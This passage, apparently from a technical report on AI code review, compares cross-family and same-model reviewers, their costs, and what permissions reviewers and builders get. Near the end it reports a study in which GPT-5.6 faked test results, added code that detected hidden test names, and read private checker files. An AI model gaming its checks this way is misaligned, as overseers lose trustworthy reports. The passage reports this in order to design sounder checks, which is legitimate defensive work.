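A team can use more than one reviewer. In the first run, without seeing the request, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64, or 42.7%. The mixed pair's 14-point lead was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 22 points.

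If the two reviewers had found errors independently, they would have shared about 56 × 64 ÷ 150 = 24 errors and found about 96 together. They found 11 fewer because they tended to miss the same errors. In the formula for joint misses, the correlation between their misses was about 0.31.

Reviews by the same model overlapped more than reviews by different models. On average, two Claude reviews shared 52% of the errors that either of them found, while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review shared 46%. Claude's reviews from the original session and from a fresh one shared 60%, so it found mostly the same errors in both.

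**However, GPT-5.4's single review found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews combined.** The mixed pair might have done better simply because it included a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work where every session succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors, while two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference was only 4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2 to 10.

The mixed pair therefore gained 14 points over two Claude reviews and 4 points over two GPT-5.4 reviews. If the effects of ability and model difference are additive, averaging these gains cancels out ability and leaves 9 points for the difference between the models. This estimate is probably too high because the mixed pair used the best of Claude's three runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. With other combinations of runs, the mixed pair found as little as 44.7%, less than two GPT-5.4 reviews found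 in the comparison above.

A third family added very little. Including a Gemini 2.5 Pro review raised the total from 85 errors to 87.

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested a review system that combines Codex and Gemini on eight cases, each with a planted defect, and ran every case three times. The system found the defect in 14 of 24 runs with one round of review, and in 22 of 24 with a second round. The p-value for this gain is 0.017 if the 24 runs are treated as independent, but runs of the same case tend to succeed or fail together, so the evidence is closer to eight observations than to 24. After Kwon corrected for this, the p-value was 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

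Chance variation between runs was as large as the effects Kwon was looking for. Two versions of the system used identical prompts in the first round, yet one found the defect in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20. Showing each model the other family's findings in the second round did not measurably help, though Kwon had expected it to. The system found 18 defects with the findings shown and 22 with them hidden.

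### Withholding the request

A reviewer that sees the user's request might check the work only against that request and miss problems it doesn't mention. Song tested this by withholding the request. F1 rose by 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song did not test whether chance could explain these changes. The gain for Flash also excludes eight failed sessions, and drops to 0.9 points when failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.

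GPT-5.4's average combines large changes in opposite directions. Without the request, its F1 fell from 37.2% to 29.8% on code and rose from 15.4% to 25.8% on presentation scripts. Farrag's study of software designs also showed that a reviewer misses more defects when it does not know what the user agreed to. A small possible gain in independence is therefore a weak reason to hide the request.

### False alarms from unfamiliar tools

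A reviewer from another family can also object to things the builder got right. The outside models raised 1,995 false alarms in Song's experiment, and Song attributes 187 of them (9.4%) to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged a tool or feature associated with the builder's model as nonexistent. For example, an outside model might object to a correct tutorial on Claude Code because one of the commands was not in its training data. Song sorted the false alarms by keyword and did not check the results by hand.

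These reviewers also labelled 54.7% of their false alarms major or critical, compared with 28.2% for Claude. A programmer who starts with the findings labelled most serious would therefore spend more time on false alarms from the outside models, although some of these false alarms may be real defects that nobody planted.

### Weak points in Song's data

The Claude reviews are the weakest part of the comparison, because they come from the earlier experiment's unverified records. The GPT-5.4 reviews have raw output, but they ran inside Codex, which can read files in its working folder. Song has no record of which folder that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the answer files, but it could still have seen them.

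Nobody audited the program that matched findings to planted errors. It can credit a finding for naming the right line even if the finding describes a different problem. It also relies on Korean keywords, which may have lowered Claude's score, because Claude wrote 20 of its 30 first-run reviews in English while the other models wrote mostly in Korean.

The errors may favour same-model review. Claude wrote the work and, in separate sessions, planted the errors, so it was able to describe each one as an error. Planted errors are therefore a poor test of whether another family would catch a builder's real misconceptions. Because Claude was the only builder, the experiment also can't show whether GPT-5.4 would lose its lead when reviewing its own family's work.

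Song looked for support in ReaLMistake, an older public collection of errors in model responses. GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B had each checked their own responses, and Claude 3 Opus had checked both sets. When a Claude review replaced one of two same-model reviews, the share of faulty responses that were caught rose by 0.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval of −1 to 2. The share rose for GPT-4's responses and fell for Llama's. False alarms also rose for GPT-4's and fell for Llama's, as they would if Claude were just stricter than GPT-4 and more lenient than Llama.

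### New models or new personas?

A cheaper way to get variety is to keep one model and give it a different persona. In August 2026, the blogger clementzach compared the two approaches on about 400 short Python problems with tests. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, both told to be cautious and thorough, each wrote solutions. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions, once with the cautious persona and once with a creative one that cared less about rules.

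Each model reviewed both its own code and the other's, so a regression could separate a reviewer's general ability from the effect of reviewing its own code. Every review was a single call at a medium reasoning setting. This design is close to a fair comparison, which GitHub's and Microsoft's tests don't provide.

The odds of catching a bug were about a third lower when the reviewer had written the program. A reviewer that caught 33% of the bugs in the other model's code would, on this estimate, catch about 25% in its own. Giving the reviewer a creative persona raised the odds by about a fifth. All the builders were cautious, so the creative reviewers may have done better either because they differed from the builder or because that persona suits reviewing.

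The result needs replication. The post gives an overall detection rate of 12.1%, but the regression implies about 30%. The post also describes the persona effect as substantial in one place and too small to measure in another. The regression covers only defective programs, so it doesn't show whether a model also rejected more of the other model's sound programs.

Better detection did not lead to better programs. After the reviewers had fixed the bugs they reported, pairs of different models left about as many faulty programs as same-model pairs, because review rarely turned a failing program into a working one. A reviewer can also do net harm, as GPT-5.5 did when it revised Claude's drafts in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*.

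Song also compared changing the role with changing the model in a small security audit. Three models from different families examined two C libraries as an attacker, a defender and a software architect. On average, about 23% of the combined findings overlapped when one model changed roles, and about 15% overlapped when the role stayed the same and the model changed. Different models therefore reported more varied problems than different roles did. But nobody checked whether the problems were real, and two reviewers that raise unrelated false alarms will also overlap very little.

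### When the builder's own model does better

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, found that a reviewer from another family detected fewer defects than a reviewer using the same model as the builder. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from detailed specifications. The reviewer was either the same model in a fresh session or GPT-5.5. Each reviewer wrote tests from the specification before seeing the code, then added more after reading it. Sion and April measured how many of 46 planted faults the tests detected over five runs.

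| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Tokens per run |
|---|---:|---:|
| The builder | 85.1% | (part of building) |
| The same model in a fresh session | 95.4% | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5 in a fresh session | 85.1% | 70,000 |

The fresh Claude session did better than GPT-5.5 on 13 faults, worse on none, and the same on the other 33. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, and the difference was highly significant. Two of the faults resemble the cache leak. The builder had correctly linked certain keys to a user, but its tests never checked this, so they missed every faulty version that linked the keys to a login session instead. The fresh Claude session caught these faults in 6 of 10 chances.

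Both reviewers had the same instructions and three-round limit. Sion and April acknowledge that the reviewers were not matched in ability. Claude also used nearly twice as many tokens as GPT-5.5, which might have caught more defects if it had used as many.

Some of Claude's tests also rejected behaviour that the specification allowed. After Sion and April corrected a fault in their own test-running software, Claude's tests still blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, while GPT-5.5's blocked none. A team that ranks the two reviewers by defects found would choose Claude, but one that cares more about avoiding interruptions might choose GPT-5.5.

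As in Song's experiment, the faults were planted. The builder's final programs passed every hidden test, so it had apparently understood the specifications, leaving no misunderstanding for a reviewer from another family to correct. The experiment does show that a fresh session of the same model can think of tests that the builder left out.

### A different model or different evidence?

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, varied the reviewer's model and its source of information separately. Their agents proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing a database's structure. Two reviews checked each proposal against a reading of the system's current state, and the action went ahead only if both approved. The readings were sometimes out of date. The table shows how many unsafe actions passed:

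| Second review | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Every condition used two reviews, so the number of calls was the same. Changing the model prevented about 11 more unsafe approvals per 100, and changing the data source about 41. Two different models that read the same outdated record can easily give the same wrong answer.

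Even the 11 points may have little to do with using two different models. The first reviewer, Qwen3-4B, approved 75.0% of unsafe actions on its own, and the second, Phi-4-mini, approved 63.6%. The mixed pair approved 62.9%, almost the same as Phi-4-mini alone. Phi-4-mini was stricter in general, and also rejected 31.4% of safe actions, compared with 12.1% for Qwen3-4B.

Both reviewers are very small models, and they had to understand the evidence to benefit from it. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with questions about financial reports, the independent source no longer helped. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer, and Qwen3-4B passed slightly more wrong answers with the correct table than with the corrupted one.

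### Real mistakes by strong agents

Large coding tasks give a better picture of current agents because the builders make their own mistakes. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), agents rewrote whole repositories, for example from JavaScript to Rust, and had to preserve every behaviour. Of 520 attempts, 88 completed the change and passed every fixed test. Six reviewing agents then had an hour each to find a remaining difference in behaviour. A finding counted only if the reviewer supplied a test that passed on the original and repeatedly failed on the new version, so a reviewer could not score well just by reporting more problems. For 60 of the 88, at least one reviewer found a difference that counted.

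The benchmark study also had six reviewers examine the same 88 submissions to see whether family mattered. The reviewers found a fault in 33.9% of submissions from their own model family and 34.3% of those from other families. Switching the reviewer's model changed the success rate by about 30 points, while changing its prompt or reasoning effort changed it by about 2.

This comparison holds the submissions fixed, but Claude models produced 49 of the 88 and GPT models only 28. If one family's work contained fewer faults, that could hide a modest family effect or create a false one. Still, the 0.4-point gap is much smaller than the differences between individual reviewers, and it comes from faults that occurred naturally rather than being planted.

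## When is a stronger reviewer worth its cost?

If individual reviewers differ far more than model families do, a team could use the strongest reviewer it can afford. To limit the cost, it could build with a cheaper model and review with an expensive one. Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* similarly recommends paying for the larger model "only where its judgment is applied", such as when evaluating work before it ships.

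The saving depends on review taking less computation than building. Trębacz and colleagues argue that it does, because a builder may have to search widely for a change that works, while a reviewer only has to find something wrong with it. At OpenAI, their reviewer caught a large share of known serious problems with a small fraction of the tokens the builder used. When they cut the reviewer's budget, however, recall fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. The builder and reviewer were also the same model, so the test doesn't show what an expensive reviewer adds to a cheap builder's work.

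Even when a reviewer writes little, the text it reads costs money. UT Austin gives the example of a review with 30,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the reading costs 9 cents and the writing 1.5 cents. An agent that explores a whole codebase reads much more. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Claude Opus 5 processed between 2 and 4 million input tokens per review on average, though nearly all of this was repeated text, which providers charge for at a discount.

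### Both models in both roles

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* measured the cost of building and reviewing on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote Python programs for 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts at the same high effort setting. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code, and had to return either the original program or a complete corrected version. Each program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

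| Builder | Reviewer | Programs that passed | Faulty drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | | | $0.190 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.312 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.443 |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | | | $0.226 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.389 |
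| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.382 |

Reviews by Opus and by GPT-5.5 both improved GPT-5.5's programs, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.022 respectively after correction for the number of comparisons. Opus's reviews of its own programs had no net effect, and GPT-5.5's reviews made Opus's programs worse (p = 0.046).

Each model reviewed both sets of drafts, so we can separate the effect of using a different model family from the effect of using a better reviewer. Opus did 5.2 points better than GPT-5.5 when reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts and 8.6 points better when reviewing its own. Opus was therefore the better reviewer by an average of 6.9 points. Cross-family review did 1.7 points worse than same-model review on average, so it brought no overall benefit. These averages are rough because only ten of Opus's drafts had faults to fix.

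The result fits an older finding. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2024), Olausson, Inala and colleagues had Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 repair their own faulty programs. The gains were modest because the models gave themselves poor feedback. The largest gains came when a stronger model gave feedback to a weaker one, and human feedback helped much more than a model's own.

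#### How a weaker reviewer did harm

GPT-5.5 and Opus each fixed three of Opus's ten faulty drafts, but GPT-5.5 broke 13 of the working drafts, while Opus broke 3. In one case, Opus had written a correct program that found the median of a moving window of numbers by keeping them in a sorted list. GPT-5.5 replaced the list with a different data structure, and the new program failed.

The instructions may have encouraged this. A reviewer that must output a whole program doesn't have to decide separately whether the draft needs changing. If GPT-5.5 had only been able to post comments, Opus could have ignored any it couldn't confirm, for example with a failing test. A weaker reviewer may therefore be useful to a strong builder as long as it can't overwrite the builder's work.

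A test on real pull requests (proposed code changes) gives some support for this. Greptile, a company that sells AI code review, had the same two models review changes that Claude Code and Codex wrote. Each model found a larger share of the serious bugs in the other's code than in its own. The reviewers only reported bugs, so they could not break working code. However, the comparison did not count false alarms, which are the main way such a reviewer can do harm.

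### Why not let the stronger model build?

In the LiveCodeBench experiment, Opus's reviews of GPT-5.5's drafts cost $0.253 per task, more than the $0.226 it cost to have Opus write a program from scratch. The usual argument for a stronger reviewer, that having it review costs less than having it build, therefore failed on these tasks.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* also reports the cost per net fix, which is the total cost of the reviews divided by the number of drafts fixed minus the number broken. For Opus's reviews, this was $0.253 × 116 ÷ 21, or about $1.40. For GPT-5.5's reviews of its own drafts, it was about $0.95. But a team that starts with GPT-5.5 working alone also has a third option:

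| Change from GPT-5.5 alone | Extra programs that pass | Extra cost per task | Cost per extra program |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Add a review by GPT-5.5 | 15 | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| Add a review by Opus 4.7 | 21 | $0.25 | $1.40 |
| Have Opus 4.7 write the program | 23 | $0.04 | $0.18 |

Opus working alone cost about half as much as GPT-5.5 with an Opus review, and it was faster, at 86 seconds compared with 112. It also passed two more tasks, though that difference could easily be chance.

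UT Austin recommends dividing a system's full cost, including human review and rework, by the number of results that pass the quality check. Counting only model fees, the cost per passing program was $0.25 for Opus alone, $0.27 for GPT-5.5 alone and $0.49 for GPT-5.5 with an Opus review. GPT-5.5 was the cheaper builder, but it cost slightly more per passing program, even before counting the time spent on its failures.

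A cheap builder with a strong reviewer saves money over a strong builder only if

cost of the strong review < cost of the strong build − cost of the cheap build

The right side was $0.036, so Opus's review would have had to cost about a seventh of what it did to be worthwhile. On larger tasks, the cost gap between builders could be several dollars, and a review that reads a few files and writes a short comment might easily cost less than that. But the gap can be smaller than you'd expect from the models' prices. According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, more capable models often need fewer turns and less thinking to get a task right.

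The cheap builder's work must also be good enough for a reviewer to fix. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) tested models on DeepSWE, a set of long coding tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that runs on one workstation, solved 5 of 30 tasks by itself, so a reviewer would have had to redo most of the model's work.

#### Having the strong model delegate

Gu and Lin therefore kept the strong model as the builder and gave the small one the routine work. In their system, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol plans the change and writes the code, while Qwen searches the repository, reads files and runs tests. The strong model reads only a short report on each job. This saves money because an agent rereads its whole conversation at every step, so each file it opens adds to the cost of every later step.

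GPT-6.1-Sol solved 29 of 50 DeepSWE tasks with or without Qwen's help. With Qwen, its cost per task fell from $2.11 to $0.70, or $0.81 including Qwen at commercial prices, but the median time per task rose from 25 to 38 minutes. A model with 2 billion parameters was also a good enough helper. It solved none of the 30 tasks alone, but the pair solved 30 of 50.

That last result depended on a short instruction for the strong model to do the main coding itself. Without it, the pair with the smallest model solved only 22 tasks. Each test had only 50 tasks, so modest losses in quality could also go unnoticed. But if delegation cuts the cost of a strong build by about 60% on long tasks, a cheap builder with an expensive reviewer has a much smaller price advantage.

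### How far the LiveCodeBench result can be trusted

At least one of Opus's 26 fixes only removed formatting marks that GPT-5.5 had put around a program, which the testing software could not read, rather than correcting a bug. A short script could have done the same for free. The published examples are not a systematic sample, so they don't show how common such fixes were. If five of the 26 were like this, a script would have made those five programs pass before review, leaving Opus with 16 net fixes at $1.83 each instead of 21 at $1.40.

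It's also unclear how much of this was review. A model that must output a whole program can ignore the draft and solve the problem again. Opus's success rate and cost when reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts were close to those when it was the builder, as one would expect if it often ignored the drafts. GPT-5.5 also raised its own pass rate by 13 points by reviewing its own drafts, so at least some of the improvement came from an extra attempt rather than a stronger model.

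Newer models have replaced both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the models' ranking could change with each release, though the arithmetic will probably hold for longer. The problems were short, self-contained puzzles, which favours using the strong model as the builder. A programmer who can describe a task in a page and get the answer in one file has little reason to pay for two models.

### The price of catching a real bug

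*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested AI reviewers on real software changes. The public part of the test has 1,000 changes from 98 open-source repositories, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The original reviewers caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and the other half got through and had to be fixed later. The AI reviewer could explore the repository and was not told that a bug existed. It succeeded if its first five findings included the known bug, as judged by a majority vote of three models from different families.

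All reviewers used the same coding tool, prompt and (where available) reasoning setting. These are the averages for eight of them:

| Reviewer | Bugs people caught in review | Bugs people missed in review | All bugs | Cost per review | Minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% | 72% | $2.97 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 47% | 58% | $1.76 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% | 57% | $1.77 | 4 |
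| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 48% | 56% | $0.62 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 48% | 56% | $2.10 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65% | 45% | 55% | $1.39 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 55% | 33% | 44% | $0.13 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 23% | 33% | $0.24 | 2 |

Opus 5 caught the most bugs (71.9%), but the more expensive models in the table weren't always better. Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, caught as many bugs as GPT-5.5 for less than a third of the cost. It also beat Opus 4.6, a top model from February 2026 that caught 47.7% at about $1.20. A team that chose an expensive reviewer in the spring could have switched to a better one at half the price by the summer.

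Choosing Opus 5 over Luna costs $2.35 more per review and catches 16 more bugs in 100 defective changes, or about $15 per extra bug. But every change in the benchmark had a bug. In practice a team also pays to review sound changes, so the stronger reviewer is worth its cost only if

extra cost per review < share of changes with a bug × extra recall × cost of an escaped bug

If 20% of changes have a bug, as in the earlier invented example, the stronger reviewer is worth its cost only if the average escaped bug costs more than $2.35 ÷ (0.2 × 0.16), or about $73. The cost of a bug easily exceeds that in software that handles payments, but it may not in an internal script.

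**People's time may cost more than the model.** Opus 5 reported about six findings per review and Luna about three. If each finding takes ten minutes to check, the extra three would take half an hour, and most programmers' time is worth much more than $2.35 per half hour. If a team read only the top three findings from each model, Opus 5 would catch 63% of the bugs and Luna 53%, so much of the stronger model's advantage would remain. The benchmark does not show how many of the other findings were false alarms.

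#### Where the stronger model helps

The reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Most failures therefore came from misunderstanding code the reviewer had already found. A more capable model is more likely to prevent these failures than a longer search. Opus 5 diagnosed the bug correctly in 75% of its reviews.

The stronger reviewer's advantage was largest on new features and bug fixes, and considerably smaller on changes that only reorganised existing code. All reviewers did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of files, and better when the bug was visible in the changed lines. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* therefore suggests cheaper reviewers for small, uniform changes and stronger ones for large, mixed changes. This is a reasonable inference from the pattern of errors, but the study did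 not test a system that assigns reviewers this way.

A private codebase may also need a better reviewer than these figures suggest. On 800 further changes from two large repositories inside one company, reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in the internal code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public repositories. That difference accounted for about a fifth of the drop, and the models' unfamiliarity with company-specific knowledge may account for more. The study tested only four strong models on the internal code, so it doesn't show whether cheap reviewers lose more.

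#### Cheaper ways to improve a reviewer

Before paying for a stronger model, a team can change the prompt. The standard prompt limited reviewers to important findings. Asking instead for a comprehensive list, still ranked by severity, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's recall from 57% to 63% and slightly lowered its cost. Having Sol combine five independent reviews raised recall to only 62%, at more than five times the original cost. The comprehensive prompt did not help Opus 5, which already listed more findings by default.

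The benchmark also tested whether combining different models helps. Sol merged three candidate reviews, either all from Sol or from Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Sol. Recall was 61% for the all-Sol reviews and 60% for the mixture, at nearly the same cost. The models in the mixture had similar recall on their own, so this is fairly direct evidence that mixing them added little. However, Sol decided what to keep in both cases and may have discarded findings that only Opus had made.

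Luna caught about 36% of bugs at its lowest effort setting and 57% at its highest, which cost 23 times as much. Costs can also rise without anyone changing a setting. When Opus 5 ran inside Claude Code instead of GitHub's Copilot CLI, it started nine subagents per review on average, and the cost went up sharply.

### When a cheap reviewer is enough

A more recent paper, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), found a much smaller gap between cheap and expensive reviewers. It used 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed a standard benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, in a sealed container where they could read the code and run their own tests.

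| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Cost per review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

Haiku at high effort cost about 8% as much as Opus at medium effort and rejected 27 wrong patches, while Opus rejected 29. Using Opus would have added about $7.80 across all 90 reviews, or $3.90 for each extra wrong patch it stopped. The sample is too small to show that the two are equally good, and Haiku could be clearly worse. Haiku also gave two verdicts in an unusable format, which the study counted as rejections.

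**A strong model at low effort was poor value.** Opus at low effort cost more than five times as much as Haiku at high effort and accepted nine more wrong patches. It sometimes approved a patch without any reasoning. Raising Opus from low to medium effort cost about $0.41 for each extra wrong patch it stopped, while raising it from medium to high effort cost $2.30 per patch. Medium effort therefore gave nearly all the benefit for Opus, but Haiku needed high effort.

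These results look inconsistent with the earlier benchmark, where Haiku 4.5 caught fewer than half as many bugs as Opus 5, but Haiku 5.5 is a newer model, which probably explains some of the difference. The tasks also differed. Shen and colleagues' reviewers had a written issue and had to decide whether one patch resolved it, while the earlier reviewers had to search an ordinary change for a bug that nobody had mentioned. A cheap model may be enough for the narrower task. In Song's study, too, the cheaper of the two Gemini models scored only two to three points below the other on planted errors.

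None of the nine combinations of model and effort would be safe as the only check, because each accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable. Opus 5.5, one of the three models under test, also separately judged the stricter tests and found that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 patches. Of these six, Opus at medium effort accepted one and Haiku at high effort accepted two.

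Cheap reviewers may also find defects in patches that they accept. Haiku at high effort accepted 28 wrong patches, but its comments described the relevant defect in 16 of them. A person or a stronger model reading those comments might have stopped some of these patches, though Shen and colleagues did not test this.

### Strong advice for a cheap builder

A strong model can also help before the work is finished. With Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, a cheaper Claude model does the task and can consult a more capable one. The advisor reads the whole conversation and returns a plan or a correction, but cannot use tools or write the final code. It typically produces 1,400 to 1,800 tokens, including its reasoning, so most of the output comes from the cheaper model.

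An early correction could save more than a late review. If the builder in the cache example decides to use only the user number as the key, an advisor can object before the builder writes the code and a matching test. But the advisor sees the builder's diagnosis and all its reasoning, so it is less independent than a reviewer in a fresh session that sees only the request and the result.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that an Opus 4.6 advisor raised Sonnet 4.6's score on a set of 300 coding problems by 2.7 percentage points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%. But Sonnet used extended reasoning when it worked alone, while the pair ran with Sonnet's reasoning turned off and with a special prompt, so part of the saving may have come from those settings. The announcement also gives no result for Opus working alone, the comparison that made the stronger reviewer look expensive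 on LiveCodeBench.

The effect was larger for a weaker builder. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with an Opus advisor. Sonnet alone still scored higher, but the pair cost 85% less. Anthropic notes that the benefit shrinks as the builder's ability approaches the advisor's.

A cheap builder may also fail to recognise when it needs help. In Anthropic's tests, reminding Haiku 4.5 to consult the advisor raised its pass rate by about 7 points. But on tasks where the builder normally waited until at least the seventh turn to consult the advisor, a reminder before the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, probably because the advisor had little to go on so early. A review at the end avoids this problem because the reviewer always has the finished work.

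The advisor is a poor choice for short tasks with little to plan, and for tasks where every step needs the stronger model. For those, Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* recommends switching the main model instead. In Claude Code, the advisor also rereads the full conversation at each consultation, without the usual discount for repeated text, so frequent consultations late in a long session can become expensive.

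### When the builder is already the strongest model

A team that builds with the best model available has no stronger model to use as a reviewer. Claude Code accepts only advisors that rank at or above the main model, so only models of the same tier can advise its most capable models. Anthropic suggests pairing Opus with Opus for high-stakes tasks "where an independent check matters more than cost".

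The evidence on whether such a second look is worth paying for is mixed. On LiveCodeBench, Opus's static review of its own programs added $0.16 per task for no net gain. Opus may have done more of its checking while building, since it took more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 to write each program. But in Sion and April's experiment, a fresh session of the builder's own model wrote better tests than the builder had.

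A weaker reviewer can still catch something that a strong one misses. In the Django experiment, Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort both rejected the same 22 wrong patches. Opus also rejected 7 that Haiku missed, and Haiku rejected 5 that Opus missed. A team that used both and investigated every rejection would have stopped 34 of the 55 wrong patches, compared with 29 for Opus alone, for less than a cent more per review. Some of Haiku's five may have been unusable verdicts instead of real catches, and the team would have had a few more false rejections to investigate. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches again at high effort, it never changed its verdict, so a second Opus review might well have added less than Haiku did.

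Specialised training can make a small model more useful to a strong one. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter advisor trained on the past failures of the agent it advises. The agent already led a public ranking for financial research, and the advisor raised its score from 52.9% to 56.6%. The agent's own high-effort version scored slightly less, at 56.0%, and cost more per query. The gain is only about eight more successes in 220 questions, and good advice on financial research may be very different from a code review. Still, the result suggests that a team with records of its builder's mistakes could train a cheap reviewer to look for them.

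## What must the reviewer be able to see, run and block?

A team has to choose a reviewer's permissions separately from its model. The same Claude model can review only a diff, or it can also have the whole repository, a place to run the code and permission to block a merge (the step that adds a change to the shared code). In the cache example, a reviewer that can search the repository may find the second file that still builds the old key. One that can run the service may reproduce the leak with two tenants, but even a stronger model can do neither if it sees only the diff.

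### Separation of duties

Splitting permissions this way comes from security rules for people. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tells organisations to divide important functions among different people. This control, AC-5 or separation of duties, "helps to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion", in the wording reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. For example, an accountant who can both register a supplier and pay it can steal alone, but if one person registers suppliers and another pays them, a thief needs an accomplice. Organisations enforce the rule through accounts and access controls, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* explains, so it does not depend on anyone's good intentions.

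Software teams have applied the rule to code for years. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* lists development and testing among the jobs that different people should do. *G.3.2 Separation of duties* in P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply-chain risk, uses the rule to stop contracted developers from moving their own code into production. The equivalent for AI is a builder session that can write code but not merge it, and a reviewer session that can approve code but not write it.

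When one model fills both roles, only part of the protection remains. Access controls apply to a session or an account, whichever model runs in it, so a builder without the right to merge still cannot merge its own work. That limits the damage if one session goes wrong, perhaps because it read a malicious instruction on a web page. But the rule also assumes that two people would have to agree before they could abuse the system together, and two sessions of the same model can fail together without any agreement. If both read the same malicious file, it may sway both, and they would share any tendency to excuse shortcuts. Using a different model as the reviewer makes these shared failures less likely but does not rule them out.

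AC-5 also targets abuse, whereas most defects are honest mistakes. Dual authorization, another NIST control, is closer to code review. Under *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, two people must approve a change, and both need enough expertise to judge whether it correctly implements what the organisation agreed to. Using permissions to require a second approval does not give the reviewer that expertise.

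### What each permission secures

Read access to the whole repository lets a reviewer check what the change affects. In the benchmark of real bugs from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, fewer than half of the bugs in public repositories were visible in the changed lines. Access alone is not enough, since the reviewers in that benchmark usually opened the right file but often still missed the bug.

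Preventing the reviewer from editing protects sound work from the kind of damage GPT-5.5 did when it rewrote Opus 4.7's programs. A reviewer that rewrites a change also becomes a builder, and its edits then need review.

A reviewer that runs code needs a sandbox, an isolated environment without production passwords or unnecessary network access, because the code might delete files or send data elsewhere. If the sandbox holds a disposable copy of the repository, the reviewer can add its own tests there without permission to change the original.

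The tests that decide whether a change passes should be out of the builder's reach. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, describe how this can fail even when a model has no permission to edit the tests. While preparing a benchmark, they had GPT-5.6 repair broken software environments. The model could edit only each environment's setup file, and they accepted a repair if the tests then gave the expected results.

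An audit of the repaired environments found that some of those results were faked. Each new test was supposed to fail before a feature existed and pass afterwards. Some environments turned an early pass into a failure to make the test appear to meet this rule. Others contained code that behaved differently when it detected the name of a hidden test. Cuadron and Gupta discarded 32 environments and rebuilt the checking system.

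In the new system, the builder and the checker run in separate containers, and only the code repository passes between them. The checker starts from a clean copy, restores the test files from frozen versions and runs the builder's code without administrator rights. A skipped, deleted or renamed test counts as a failure.

The builder should not be able to read the reviewer's private files either. In a later experiment, Cuadron and Gupta deliberately sent builders some false failure messages, and the schedule of these messages was in a folder the builders could open. GPT-5.6 read at least one of the private files in 13% to 19% of runs. It resubmitted its work unchanged after 11.3% of the false messages, compared with 1.4% once the researchers had moved the files out of reach.

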